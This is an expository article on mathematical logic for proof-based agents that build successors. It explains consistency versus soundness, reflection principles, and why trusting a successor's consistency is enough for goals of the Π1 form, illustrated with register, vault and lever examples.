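# Consistency or soundness: what a proof-based agent must trust before it builds a successor

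## Agents that act on proofs, and the difference between consistent and sound

A proof-based agent is an idealised decision-maker that takes an action only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action reaches its goal. Let b stand for the sentence "the agent takes action b" and G for "the goal is reached". The agent searches through possible proofs one by one and does nothing until it finds a proof of b → G ("if the agent takes action b, the goal is reached"). Such a proof *licenses* b, meaning that the agent's rule now allows it to take b. The agent has as much time and memory as it needs, so its only limit is what it can prove from its axioms.

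The agent, here called the parent, may be able to build a successor that follows the same rule. The parent can read the successor's design and work out that the successor will never act without a proof. But the parent's own rule also requires a proof that the successor's actions will reach the goal. To get from "the successor will have proved that its action works" to "the action works", the parent has to trust the successor's axioms. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), posed this problem. It says that an agent "tiles" if its way of making decisions leads it to approve building highly similar agents, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces the study of tiling back to these theorem-proving agents, though its own results concern agents that maximise expected utility.

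How much trust the step needs depends on the kind of goal and on what it means to trust a set of axioms. Mathematical logic defines both exactly.

### Theories and coded proofs

A theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, along with the usual logical vocabulary, such as "not", "and", "if", "some number" and "every number". A few axioms specify how the operations behave, for instance that x + 0 = x and that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. The rest are induction axioms. For each formula φ(x), one of them states that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely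 many of these axioms, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, checking whether a sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a far weaker theory that replaces induction with the single axiom that every number other than zero is one more than some number. In what follows, T is any computably axiomatised theory, such as PA, that contains enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs.

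A theory of numbers can describe an agent's surroundings if those surroundings run as a step-by-step computation. The state of a vault at step t can then be calculated from t, so "the vault is open at step t" is a statement about the number t.

Numbers can describe proofs as well. Gödel assigned a number to each symbol and then encoded each sequence of numbers as a single number. One way to do this is to use the numbers as exponents of successive primes. The sequence 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the sequence. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it too has a code number. To check whether a number m codes a T-proof of φ, one decodes m, checks that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and compares the last line with φ. The philosopher Peter Smith (2009) stresses in *Back to Basics* that this check involves no open-ended search, because its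 maximum length is known in advance.

There is therefore an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when some number codes a T-proof of φ. Logicians write it □_T φ, or □φ where the theory is clear. The sentences φ and □φ can be about different things. If φ is "the vault is never opened", then φ is about every future step of the world, while □φ is about whether there is a finite string of formulas that proves φ.

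### Four kinds of goal

Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by how far one would have to search through the natural numbers to settle them, and four of these classes matter here.

| Class | Form of the sentence | A goal of this form |
|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | a bounded computation settles it | the task is done by noon |
| Σ1 | some number passes a bounded check | the task is done at some time |
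| Π1 | every number passes a bounded check | the vault is never opened |
| Π2 | for every x there is a y such that the pair passes a bounded check | every request is eventually answered |

Smith defines a sentence as Δ0 if every "some" and "every" in it has an upper bound, as in "some t up to 720". Putting an unbounded "some" in front of such a formula gives a Σ1 sentence, and putting an unbounded "every" there gives a Π1 sentence. Alternating the two further gives Σ2, Π2, Σ3 and so on. The negation of a Σ1 sentence is always Π1. For example, denying that the task is ever done means claiming that it is still undone at every time.

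These goals differ in what an observer could confirm or refute by watching the world. The first is settled by noon, whether it succeeds or fails. If the task only has to be done at some time, an observer can see it succeed but can never establish that it has failed, because it may still be done later. A single opening would refute the claim about the vault, but no number of years without one can prove it. No finite record can settle the goal about requests, because a request that has waited a century may still be answered, and a perfect record may end with the next request.

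Theories of arithmetic have a matching strength on the Σ1 side. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property that logicians call Σ1-completeness. Take the sentence "some v has 2 × v = 6", which Smith's textbook, *An Introduction to Godel Theorems*, uses as the arithmetical way to express that 6 is even. The number 3 is a witness. From the axioms x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x the theory derives, in turn:

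- 2 × 0 = 0
- 2 × 1 = 0 + 2 = 2
- 2 × 2 = 2 + 2 = 4
- 2 × 3 = 4 + 2 = 6

The last line gives a number that passes the check, and "some v has 2 × v = 6" follows from it by pure logic. Any other true Σ1 sentence can be proved the same way, because it has a witness, the check on the witness is bounded, and we can write out the check as a proof. Smith shows that even Q can prove every true Σ1 sentence, although it cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. If the task is done at step four million, T proves that it is done at some time, if necessary by a proof that goes through all four million steps.

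The same holds for sentences about proofs. The sentence □φ is Σ1, so whenever T proves φ, T also proves □φ, with the proof's code number as the witness.

Σ1-completeness guarantees that T proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it does not guarantee that the Σ1 sentences T proves are true. There is no similar guarantee that T proves every true Π1 sentence, because no single number can witness that something never happens. Proving in T that the vault is never opened requires a general argument, such as an induction showing that a vault closed at one step is still closed at the next. Such an argument is not always available in T, since by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, for every consistent T there is a true Π1 sentence that T does not prove.

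### Consistent but not sound

T is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, and T proves that 0 and 1 differ, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The arithmetical sentence Con(T) expresses this as "not □_T(0 = 1)", which means that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, like the goal about the vault.

T is *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. A sound theory is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false, but the converse fails. The standard counterexample, which Robert Solovay (2004) gave in *PA is consistent*, is PA plus the axiom "PA is not consistent". In symbols, the theory is PA + not-Con(PA), and its extra axiom is the Σ1 sentence □_PA(0 = 1).

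If PA is consistent, then PA + not-Con(PA) is also consistent. The usual reason for believing that PA is consistent is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead only from truths to truths. If PA + not-Con(PA) led to a contradiction, PA could prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent PA. But the larger theory is unsound, because it proves its added axiom, "some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

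The theory proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves of each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not. It would contradict itself only if it also proved that a particular number codes such a proof, or that no number does, and it proves neither. There are even mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as non-standard models, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further "infinite" elements that no numeral names. One of these extra elements serves as the code number.

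Solovay conceded that someone who doubts the consistency of PA may find the example unconvincing, so he offered the same construction with Q in place of PA. The argument then needs no more than primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory that logicians generally treat as the standard for finitary proof.

There are grades between consistency and soundness. For a class Γ of sentences, T is Γ-sound if every theorem of T that belongs to Γ is true. PA + not-Con(PA) is not Σ1-sound, because its axiom not-Con(PA) is a false Σ1 sentence. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) also uses n-consistency to grade theories. T is n-consistent if it stays consistent when any true Π_n sentence is added to it. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency, since T already proves every true Δ0 sentence. For n = 1 it is equivalent to Σ1-soundness. If T proves a false Σ1 sentence,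 its negation is a true Π1 sentence, and adding that to T produces a contradiction. Conversely, if adding a true Π1 sentence to T produces a contradiction, then T already proves the negation of that sentence, which is a false Σ1 sentence. For example, PA + not-Con(PA) is not 1-consistent, because adding the true Π1 sentence Con(PA) contradicts its axiom.

### Trust as a list of sentences

For the parent to use its trust in a proof, it has to state that trust in the language of its axioms. With consistency this is easy, since Con(T) is a single sentence. Soundness is harder. No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and so, as Łełyk and Walsh note, the claim that every theorem of T is true needs an additional truth predicate. The usual substitute is the *reflection schema*, which consists of the sentences

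□_T φ → φ

one for each sentence φ. If T is sound, all of them are true. If T is unsound, at least one is false, namely the one for a false theorem of T.

Con(T) is the instance of the soundness schema □_T φ → φ in which φ is "0 = 1", namely □_T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is refutable, this implication can hold only if □_T(0 = 1) is false, which is what Con(T) states. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds that any other sentence the theory refutes would work as well. A parent that trusts only the consistency of T therefore has one instance of the schema, while a parent that trusts its soundness has all of them.

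The theory PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent but not sound. It does not prove 0 = 1, so its reflection instance for 0 = 1 is true. But it does prove the sentence "PA is inconsistent", which is false, so its reflection instance for that sentence is false.

The schema applies to one sentence at a time, and logicians call it *local* reflection. *Uniform* reflection covers formulas with a variable: "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". Let φ(x) be "request x is eventually answered". Local reflection has a separate instance for each request, while uniform reflection covers all requests in one sentence. Suppose the parent has shown that, for every x, T proves that request x is eventually answered. With uniform reflection it can conclude that every request is eventually answered. The local instances do not give it that conclusion, because a finite proof can use only finitely many of them. *Implicit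 Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) describes it as well known that the uniform principle is properly stronger than the local one. For a fixed class such as Σ1 or Π2, arithmetic can define truth for sentences of that class, so one sentence is enough to express uniform reflection for the whole class.

An agent that acts on proofs can use a true reflection sentence only if it proves that sentence. PA is sound, so every instance □φ → φ of its reflection schema is true. But by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove even the instance for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem, it proves an instance only when it also proves φ.

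## What the parent has to prove before it builds

Building a successor is one of the parent's possible actions, so the parent's rule covers it too. The parent may build only after proving that building leads to the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) announced it and lists this problem among the key open problems on MIRI's research agenda. Most of the proof is routine, and only one step requires trust.

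### A successor that may do nothing

For example, suppose a machine has two registers, each holding a number. The outcome is worth $20 if the numbers end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, $0 if the registers stay untouched, and -$1000 otherwise.

The numbers 2 and 6 solve the puzzle. But suppose the parent leaves the work to a successor. The successor writes the first pair x and y for which it finds a proof of "if the successor writes x and y, the sum is 8 and the product is 12".

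The parent may be unable to know in advance that this search will end. If the two whole numbers needed a sum of 8 and a product of 13, for example, no pair would work, because pairs with a sum of 8 have products of 0, 7, 12, 15 or 16. A successor with sound axioms would then search forever and leave the registers alone. That outcome is worth $0, the same as if the parent had built nothing.

A parent that insisted on proving "if I build, the goal is reached" would therefore reject successors that can do no harm. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff allow for this with a second acceptable outcome, written ∅, which means that nothing of importance has changed. In the example, ∅ is the sentence "the registers are untouched". The parent now has to prove

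build → (∅ or G)

where "build" stands for "the parent builds this successor". If the successor may build a successor in its turn, its own rule needs the same allowance, and "∅ or G" replaces G throughout. The rest of the argument stays the same.

A machine that never does anything also satisfies "∅ or G", so the proof protects the parent against the $1000 penalty but doesn't guarantee it the $20.

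### The derivation

Let the successor take at most one action, with a longer plan counting as a single action b. As before, □ refers to proofs from the successor's axioms, and b now stands for "the successor takes action b". The parent's argument has five lines, each of which begins with the assumption that the parent builds the successor:

1. For every b, if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
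2. For every b, if the successor takes b, then b → G.
3. For every b, if the successor takes b, then G.
4. If the successor takes no action, then ∅.
5. Either ∅ or G.

The parent proves line 1 from the successor's design. The successor sends the command for an action b to the registers only after its proof checker has accepted a proof of b → G. So whenever the successor takes b, such a proof exists. The parent can prove this without running the successor or knowing which action it will take.

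Line 3 follows from line 2 because b and b → G together give G. Line 4 follows from the design and the fact that nothing else touches the registers. Line 5 combines the two cases.

That leaves the step from line 1 to line 2, which goes from a claim about proofs to a claim about the registers. Suppose that the successor's axioms are inconsistent. They then prove every sentence, including "if the successor writes 3 and 5, the product is 12". A successor with these axioms can find that proof, write 3 and 5, and incur the penalty. Line 1 is still true of it, because it did have a proof. However carefully the parent inspects the program, then, line 1 alone will not give it line 2. It needs a further premise about the axioms:

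for every b, □(b → G) → (b → G)

This is uniform reflection, restricted to sentences about actions and the goal. The variable b is there because the parent does not know which action the successor will take.

The parent could avoid the premise by proving b → G itself for every action b available to the successor. But then every action would reach the goal, and the successor would have no reason to search for a proof. In the register example, some actions don't reach the goal, since writing 3 and 5 gives the wrong product.

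### The same gap with probabilities and degrees of success

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive a parallel difficulty for agents that compare expected utilities (the probability-weighted average values of possible outcomes) instead of treating success as all or nothing. Such an agent has a fallback policy that gives a default action for every observation. It also has a suggester, a program it does not fully trust, which proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

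For the registers, the default would be to leave them alone, so the fallback policy has the same role as ∅. Fallenstein and Soares relate this division of labour to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's wish for a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester has to make the system probably beneficial, while a harmless default and a checked proof make it almost certainly not destructive.

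Now let the proposed action be a rewrite, after which a successor of the same kind will make the next decision. The parent has to establish three things:

- The expected utility of the rewrite is the average, over everything the successor might observe, of the utility of what the successor then does. (An extra term covers the possibility that the successor stops working as designed.)
- If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the parent's default.
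- Whatever the successor observes, its actual choice is at least as good as its default.

The first two are assumptions about the environment. For the claim about the successor's actual choice, the parent reads the successor's code and finds that, for each observation, the successor either takes its default or has a proof that its choice is at least as good as the default. If it takes the default, there is nothing more to show. If it has a proof, the parent must infer from the proof's existence that the choice really is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares use uniform reflection for the successor's theory to justify this inference. Adding probabilities or degrees of success changes the sentence that the successor proves, but the parent still has to trust the proof.

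### When the parent already has the proof

The parent needs this trust only for proofs it has not seen. Suppose it has the successor's proof, a list of formulas ending in b → G. If the parent accepts every axiom the proof uses, it can follow the lines as its own reasoning and conclude b → G. The successor's theory does not need to be sound in general, because the parent relies only on the lines it has checked.

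There is an exact version of this point. For each particular number n, T proves the sentence

if n codes a T-proof of φ, then φ

and it does so without any reflection principle. If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ by that very proof, and the implication follows. If n does not code one, T can verify this by a bounded check, and the implication holds because its first half is false. T therefore proves the implication for n = 0, for n = 1, and so on through every possible proof. The reflection sentence □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that the implication holds for all n at once. That is the claim the parent needs when the successor will find its proof later, and the separate cases do not add up to it.

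So a parent could do without trust by finding the successor's proof in advance, but it would then have done the thinking it wanted a successor for. With the registers, it would work out that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and might as well write the numbers itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that a parent should not have to know exactly what its successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. This is why the successor's actions appear in the derivation only under "for every b".

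As a compromise, a second program can find the proof and the parent can check it before anything happens, as with the suggester of Fallenstein and Soares. This helps because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. But the second program only advises, so the parent has to be present at every decision. A parent that rewrites itself will not be there to check the proofs that its successor finds afterwards, so it has to decide beforehand whether to trust those proofs as a class.

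### One action, finitely many, or all of them

How much reflection the parent needs depends partly on how many actions the successor has. Suppose that the successor controls three buttons. The parent can write out three sentences:

- □(b₁ → G) → (b₁ → G)
- □(b₂ → G) → (b₂ → G)
- □(b₃ → G) → (b₃ → G)

If the parent can also prove that the successor has no other actions, these three sentences let it derive line 2 from line 1. Each is an instance of local reflection, so the parent doesn't need uniform reflection. The same method works for any finite list that the parent can write out in full. If each register holds a whole number from 0 to 255, the parent must write out 65,536 pairs and assume an instance for each, which an agent with unlimited time can do. Fallenstein and Soares also assume finitely many observations and actions, so a finite set of local instances would have been enough for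 their derivation. They instead code the observations and actions as numbers and use the uniform schema, which covers all the cases in one sentence.

If the registers can hold numbers of any size, no finite list covers the successor's options. The parent can then turn to uniform reflection, in which the variable reaches inside the box. In "for every x, □φ(x) → φ(x)", the part □φ(x) means that T proves the particular sentence obtained by writing the numeral for x into φ. The philosopher Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, calls this "de re provability", provability *of* a given number. He also cites a result of Solomon Feferman's from 1962, that over PA the uniform schema is equivalent to another one:

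if, for every x, T proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds for every x

This second schema is strong enough to give uniform reflection, the statement that for all x and n, if n codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x). T proves this implication for each particular x and n, and PA can prove that T does so. The schema then gives the implication for all x and n together.

Even when the successor has infinitely many possible actions, the parent does not always need uniform reflection. Suppose the successor's whole world is a computation that the axioms describe completely. "The successor takes b" is then a Σ1 sentence, so T proves it if it is true, and a theory such as PA can prove that this holds for every b. When the successor takes b, T therefore proves both b and b → G, and so proves G. The parent can conclude □G without knowing which action the successor took, and then needs only the local instance □G → G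 to conclude G.

This shortcut requires a single goal sentence and a world with no unknown inputs. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) discusses a puzzle where neither condition holds. Someone asks a program one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every later program in any chain of accepted successors that starts with it. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever it finds a proof that Y is good. An observer who trusts the proofs can see that this design is good. The program itself can prove that every successor it accepts will have a proof of goodness, but not that every such successor will be good, so it does not accept a copy of itself. Y could be any of infinitely many programs, and "Y is good" is a different sentence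 for each, so the missing premise is "for every Y, if there is a proof that Y is good, then Y is good", which is uniform reflection again. Payor's remedy is to change the rule for accepting successors.

All these derivations use much less than the full soundness of the successor's axioms. Fallenstein and Soares assume uniform reflection for every formula but apply it to only one, the comparison between the successor's choice and its default. The parent with the two registers doesn't need to trust what the successor's axioms prove about prime numbers, or anything else unrelated to the registers. It needs to know that if the successor proves b → G, then b → G is true. How weak can a principle be and still let the parent infer b → G from □(b → G)?

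## Goals for which trusting consistency is enough

For some goals, the parent needs to trust only Con(T), the statement that the successor's axioms T are consistent. If they are, every Π1 sentence they prove is true. "The vault is never opened" can be written as a Π1 sentence, so a parent with that goal can often do without the rest of the reflection schema.

### Why a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence

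Suppose T proves "the vault is never opened", but the vault is open at step 500. A bounded computation gives the state of the vault at step 500, and T can reproduce that computation line by line. So T also proves "the vault is open at step 500". The two sentences contradict each other, so T is inconsistent.

The same argument works for any Π1 sentence π. If π is false, its negation is a true Σ1 sentence, and T proves every true Σ1 sentence. If T also proves π, then T is inconsistent.

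So even the unsound theory PA + not-Con(PA) proves only true Π1 sentences. The argument doesn't rule out its false axiom, which is a Σ1 sentence. The negation of a false Σ1 sentence is a true Π1 sentence, which T may be unable to prove, so T can prove the false sentence and still be consistent.

### How the parent proves this for itself

The parent has to derive this result from its own axioms, and it has to do so without knowing whether the vault will be opened. For this it uses a stronger fact than Σ1-completeness. For every Σ1 sentence σ, a theory such as PA proves

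σ → □σ

Logicians call this *provable* Σ1-completeness. It lets the parent say in advance, "if the task is ever done, T proves that it is done".

PA proves this by describing how to construct the proof in T. It first shows by induction on y that, for all x and y, T proves the correct value of x + y. For y = 0 this is an axiom. If T proves x + y = z, one more step gives x + (y + 1) = z + 1. Multiplication is similar. PA then extends the result to all bounded checks, which combine finitely many such calculations, and to Σ1 sentences, where a number that passes the check serves as the witness.

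With this fact the parent can argue as follows for any Π1 sentence π:

1. Suppose Con(T) and □π, but not π.
2. Since "not π" is a true Σ1 sentence, □(not π).
3. From □π and □(not π) it follows that □(0 = 1).
4. This contradicts Con(T), so π is true.

From Con(T), the parent can therefore derive □π → π for every Π1 sentence π. Conversely, these instances imply Con(T), because 0 = 1 is Δ0, and hence Π1, and □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). Trusting that T is consistent is therefore equivalent to trusting that T is sound for Π1 sentences.

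Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues (2014) prove a general version in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*. For any class of sentences that includes 0 = 1, reflection for that class is equivalent to the consistency of T if the background theory can prove that T proves every true negation of a sentence in the class. The negations of Π1 sentences are Σ1, so for Π1 sentences this condition is provable Σ1-completeness.

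The parent does not need strong axioms for any of this. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* reports a version of the result that holds in S¹₂, a theory too weak to prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. In S¹₂, consistency is equivalent to both local and uniform reflection for sentences stating that every number passes a sufficiently simple check. The distinction between the two kinds of reflection mattered for a successor with infinitely many possible actions, but it disappears for these sentences because the four-line argument also works when π contains a variable.

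The result also follows from treating a Π1 goal as an infinite list of goals with deadlines. If T proves that the vault is closed at every step, then for each t it proves the Δ0 sentence "the vault is closed at step t". A parent that trusts T about every bounded computation can therefore conclude that the vault is closed at every step. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) gives the general rule that uniform reflection for Πₙ₊₁ sentences is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σₙ sentences. Łełyk and Walsh add that both are equivalent to n-consistency. The vault goal is the case n = 0, while Π2 goals belong to the case n = 1, for which ordinary consistency is too weak.

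### From consistency to permission to build

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* applies this to agents that build successors. The short note came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and describes work Fallenstein did with Paul Christiano. It constructs an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, and shows for which goals an agent can use such a proof.

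Let b be a Δ0 sentence, such as "the successor pulls the lever at step 10". Let G be a Π1 goal of the form "for every t, g(t)", where g(t) is a bounded check such as "the vault is closed at step t". Then b → G is equivalent to

for every t, if b, then g(t)

The part after "for every t" is a bounded check, so the whole sentence is Π1. Con(T) therefore gives the parent the premise that was missing from its derivation:

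for every b, □(b → G) → (b → G)

The parent can now build the successor. If the successor may also build a successor, "∅ or G" replaces G, and the same reasoning works as long as ∅ is also Δ0 or Π1. For example, "the registers are never touched, or the vault is never opened" is equivalent to "for every s and t, the registers are untouched at step s or the vault is closed at step t". This is Π1, because a single number can code the pair s and t.

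Consistency is also enough for the machine with two registers if the goal concerns their contents at a fixed time, say step 100. Suppose a successor with axioms T wrote 3 and 5 at step 10, after proving that doing so would make the product of the registers 12 at step 100. T would also prove that the successor wrote 3 and 5, and that the product was 15 at step 100, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the successor never makes this mistake.

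The parent still has to prove Con(T). If the successor uses the parent's own axioms, Gödel's second theorem prevents this, however modest the goal.

### What the argument assumes about the world

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which means that, for every t, the world is not destroyed before time t. The goal is Π1 if "the world is not destroyed before time t" is Δ0. Fallenstein notes that this condition holds if, for instance, the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t.

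Computability matters because T must be able to prove that the goal has failed. If fixed rules determine each state of the world from the one before, T can derive the history up to the moment of destruction. If the world contains a process that no program can reproduce, the world may be destroyed without T proving it. T could then be consistent and still wrongly prove that the world is never destroyed.

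The limit on computation matters less. It bounds the code number of a history of the first t steps, so the quantifier in "some history" is bounded. Without the limit, the parent can still state the goal as "no number codes a correct history in which the world is destroyed", which is a Π1 sentence however long the histories are.

Many worlds also have inputs that the axioms do not predict. Suppose that visitors can press buttons near the vault. If a visitor's choice leads to the vault being open at step 500, T may have no way to prove that it is open then, because nothing in the axioms determines what the visitor does. The parent can deal with this by requiring the successor to prove a sentence about all possible inputs:

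for every finite sequence of inputs, if the successor takes b on those inputs, the vault is closed at the end of them

This is again Π1, since a number can code a finite sequence of inputs. If the vault opens after the successor takes b, the inputs that led to it are a counterexample that T can check. But the requirement is stricter than the original one, because the successor must now reject an action even if it would fail only on a combination of buttons that no visitor will ever press.

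### Classifying an action and a goal

The sentence b → G is false only if b happens and G fails. Consistency protects the parent when T would prove both of these facts, because T could not then prove b → G without contradicting itself. In a computable world, the parent can therefore check two things:

1. If the successor takes the action, would some finite record of the world show that it did?
2. If the goal fails, would some finite record show that it failed?

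Consistency is enough if the action's description is Δ0 or Σ1 and the goal is Δ0 or Π1.

This allows slightly more actions than Fallenstein's condition, which requires b to be Δ0. For example, the description "the successor pulls the lever at some time" is Σ1. The sentence "if the successor pulls the lever at some time, the vault is never opened" is equivalent to "for every s and t, if the successor pulls the lever at step s, the vault is closed at step t", which is Π1.

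Goals with deadlines pass the test, such as "the task is done by noon" and "every request is answered within an hour". The second is Π1, since a single request that has waited longer than an hour refutes it. Neither goal passes without its deadline.

The wording of a goal can leave its logical form unclear. In the register example, "the numbers end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12" could mean that they have this sum and product at step 100, which is Δ0. It could also mean that they have them at every step from some point onwards, which is Σ2. No finite record can show that the Σ2 goal has failed, since a wrong pair may still be corrected later.

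A goal written as a Π2 sentence can also be equivalent to a Π1 sentence. For example, if a server deletes every request that has waited for an hour, "every request is eventually answered" is equivalent to "every request is answered within an hour". The parent can treat this goal as Π1 if the successor's axioms prove that the first sentence implies the second and the parent's axioms prove that the second implies the first.

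The table gives the form of b → G for the combinations of action and goal that matter here.

| Action | Goal with a fixed deadline (Δ0) | Goal that something never happens (Π1) |
|---|---|---|
| "pull the lever at step 10" (Δ0) | Δ0: consistency is enough | Π1: consistency is enough |
| "pull the lever at some time" (Σ1) | Π1: consistency is enough | Π1: consistency is enough |
| "never touch the lever" (Π1) | Σ1: consistency is not enough in general | in general neither Σ1 nor Π1: consistency is not enough |

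### An action that never ends

The last row of the table may be surprising because "never touch the lever" and "never open the vault" sound equally harmless, but the first is the condition in b → G and the second is the conclusion. If b is the statement that every number passes a check, then b → G means that some number fails the check or G holds, so the "every" in b becomes "some".

For an example where this fails, let T be PA + not-Con(PA). Suppose the successor checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, one per step, and touches the lever exactly when it reaches a number that codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. Let b be "the successor never touches the lever". PA proves that b is equivalent to Con(PA). Suppose a timer will open the vault at step 1000 unless the successor has touched the lever by then, and let G be "the vault is never opened".

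T has not-Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that the successor will touch the lever at some time, which is "not b". "Not b" implies b → G by logic alone, so T also proves b → G, and this proof licenses b. But PA is consistent, so no number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. The successor therefore never touches the lever, and the vault opens at step 1000. The action takes place and the goal fails, even though the successor had a valid proof from consistent axioms.

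T proves true statements about the vault here, but a false one about what the successor does later. T can check the first thousand numbers, so it proves that the lever is untouched at step 1000 and that the vault opens. Adding a deadline only to the goal would therefore not help, because T also proves, again vacuously, "if the successor never touches the lever, the vault is closed at step 1000".

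A deadline for the action does help. Suppose the action is "the successor does not touch the lever during the first 1000 steps". This statement is Δ0, and T proves it by running through those steps. T also proves that the vault opens, so if T is consistent, it cannot prove that this action keeps the vault closed. The description doesn't cover what the successor does after step 1000, so the parent has to deal separately with any later touch that could cause harm.

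### What a deadline costs

Trusting consistency can also be enough for an open-ended goal if the parent gives its successor a deadline. Suppose the parent wants the task done at some time. It can keep this goal for itself and build a successor that follows a stricter rule: before taking action b, the successor must prove "if b, the task is done by noon". From Con(T), the parent can conclude that any statement of this form the successor proves is true. So if the successor takes b, the task will be done by noon, and therefore at some time.

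A successor whose goal includes a deadline turns down some useful actions. If the deadline is noon, it will not take an action that completes the task at 12:05, even if it can prove that the action will do so. The parent can reduce this loss by choosing a later deadline. Even "by step 10¹⁰⁰" is a Δ0 condition, so trusting consistency is still enough, but the parent then has no assurance that the task will be done any sooner.

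Alternatively, the successor can choose the deadline by searching for a number d and a proof of "if b, the task is done by step d". The parent does not know which d the successor will find, but Con(T) gives it uniform reflection for these sentences, which covers every d at once.

If T is sound, b is Δ0 and the world has no unknown inputs, this rule excludes no action that the successor could have justified without a deadline. Suppose T proves that if b happens, the task is eventually done. If b happens, the task is done at some particular step d, and T can prove this by calculating the history up to d. If b does not happen, T can prove that too, and "if b, the task is done by step d" follows for any d. The proof may be harder to find, however, because a short argument that the task must eventually be finished is no longer enough. In the worst case, the proof has to go through every step up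 to d.

For a goal such as "every request is eventually answered", a single deadline is not enough. The parent needs a rule f that sets a time limit for each request, so that the goal becomes "every request x is answered within f(x) steps". If f is a simple function such as x² or 2ˣ, this is a Π1 sentence. But the parent must choose f before it knows what servers the successor might design. Whatever f it chooses, a server that takes f(x) + 1 steps to answer each request x meets the original goal but not the new one.

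Adding a deadline to a goal that is already Π1 does not reduce the trust the agent needs. For example, changing "the vault is never opened" to "the vault stays closed until step 1000" requires no less trust, and it permits the successor to open the vault at step 1001.

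## How a successor with consistent axioms can still fail

Suppose the parent wants a lever to be pressed at some time, with no deadline. No finite record of the world can show that this Σ1 goal has failed, so a successor with consistent axioms can be wrong about it without contradicting itself.

### A valid proof and a lever that nobody presses

Suppose the successor reasons in PA + not-Con(PA). This theory is consistent but unsound, because it adds to PA the false axiom that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. Only one robot arm can reach the lever, and the successor can permanently give a program control of this arm. The program checks the numbers in order from 0, one per step, and presses the lever if it finds one that codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1.

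Let b be "the successor starts the program at some time" and let G be "the lever is pressed at some time". The successor proves b → G as follows:

1. Some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. (This is the extra axiom.)
2. Let n be the smallest such number.
3. If the successor starts the program, the program checks n after n further steps.
4. The program then presses the lever.

The proof is valid, so it permits b, and the successor starts the program. But PA is consistent, so the program runs forever without finding the number it is looking for, and the lever never moves.

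Nothing the successor observes contradicts its axioms, however long it waits. The axioms prove that the program eventually presses the lever, but for each particular step they also prove, correctly, that the lever is still unpressed at that step.

A parent that accepts Con(PA) would reject this successor. It can prove that the program will never press the lever, because Con(PA) implies that the number the program is searching for does not exist. It can also prove that PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent, so it knows that a successor's consistency is not enough to justify building it. The parent has a similar difficulty with a successor that uses plain PA, so the problem is not limited to successors with strange axioms.

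### A successor that uses plain PA

In this version of the example, the lever, the arm and the program stay the same, but the successor reasons in PA. Its only possible action is to start the program, and ∅ is the statement that it never does. The parent's axioms are PA + Con(PA). To build the successor, the parent must prove that either ∅ or G will hold.

Let σ be the Σ1 sentence not-Con(PA). The successor starts the program exactly if PA proves σ:

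- If PA proves σ, it also proves b → G by the argument above. The successor searches through all proofs, so it finds this one and starts the program.
- If the successor starts the program, it has found a PA-proof of b → G. Since b is now a true Σ1 sentence, PA proves b as well, and therefore G. The program presses the lever only if it finds a contradiction in PA, so PA also proves σ.

The parent can follow this reasoning. It also knows from Con(PA) that the program would never press the lever. So the successor is acceptable only if it never starts the program, and the parent has to prove that PA does not prove σ.

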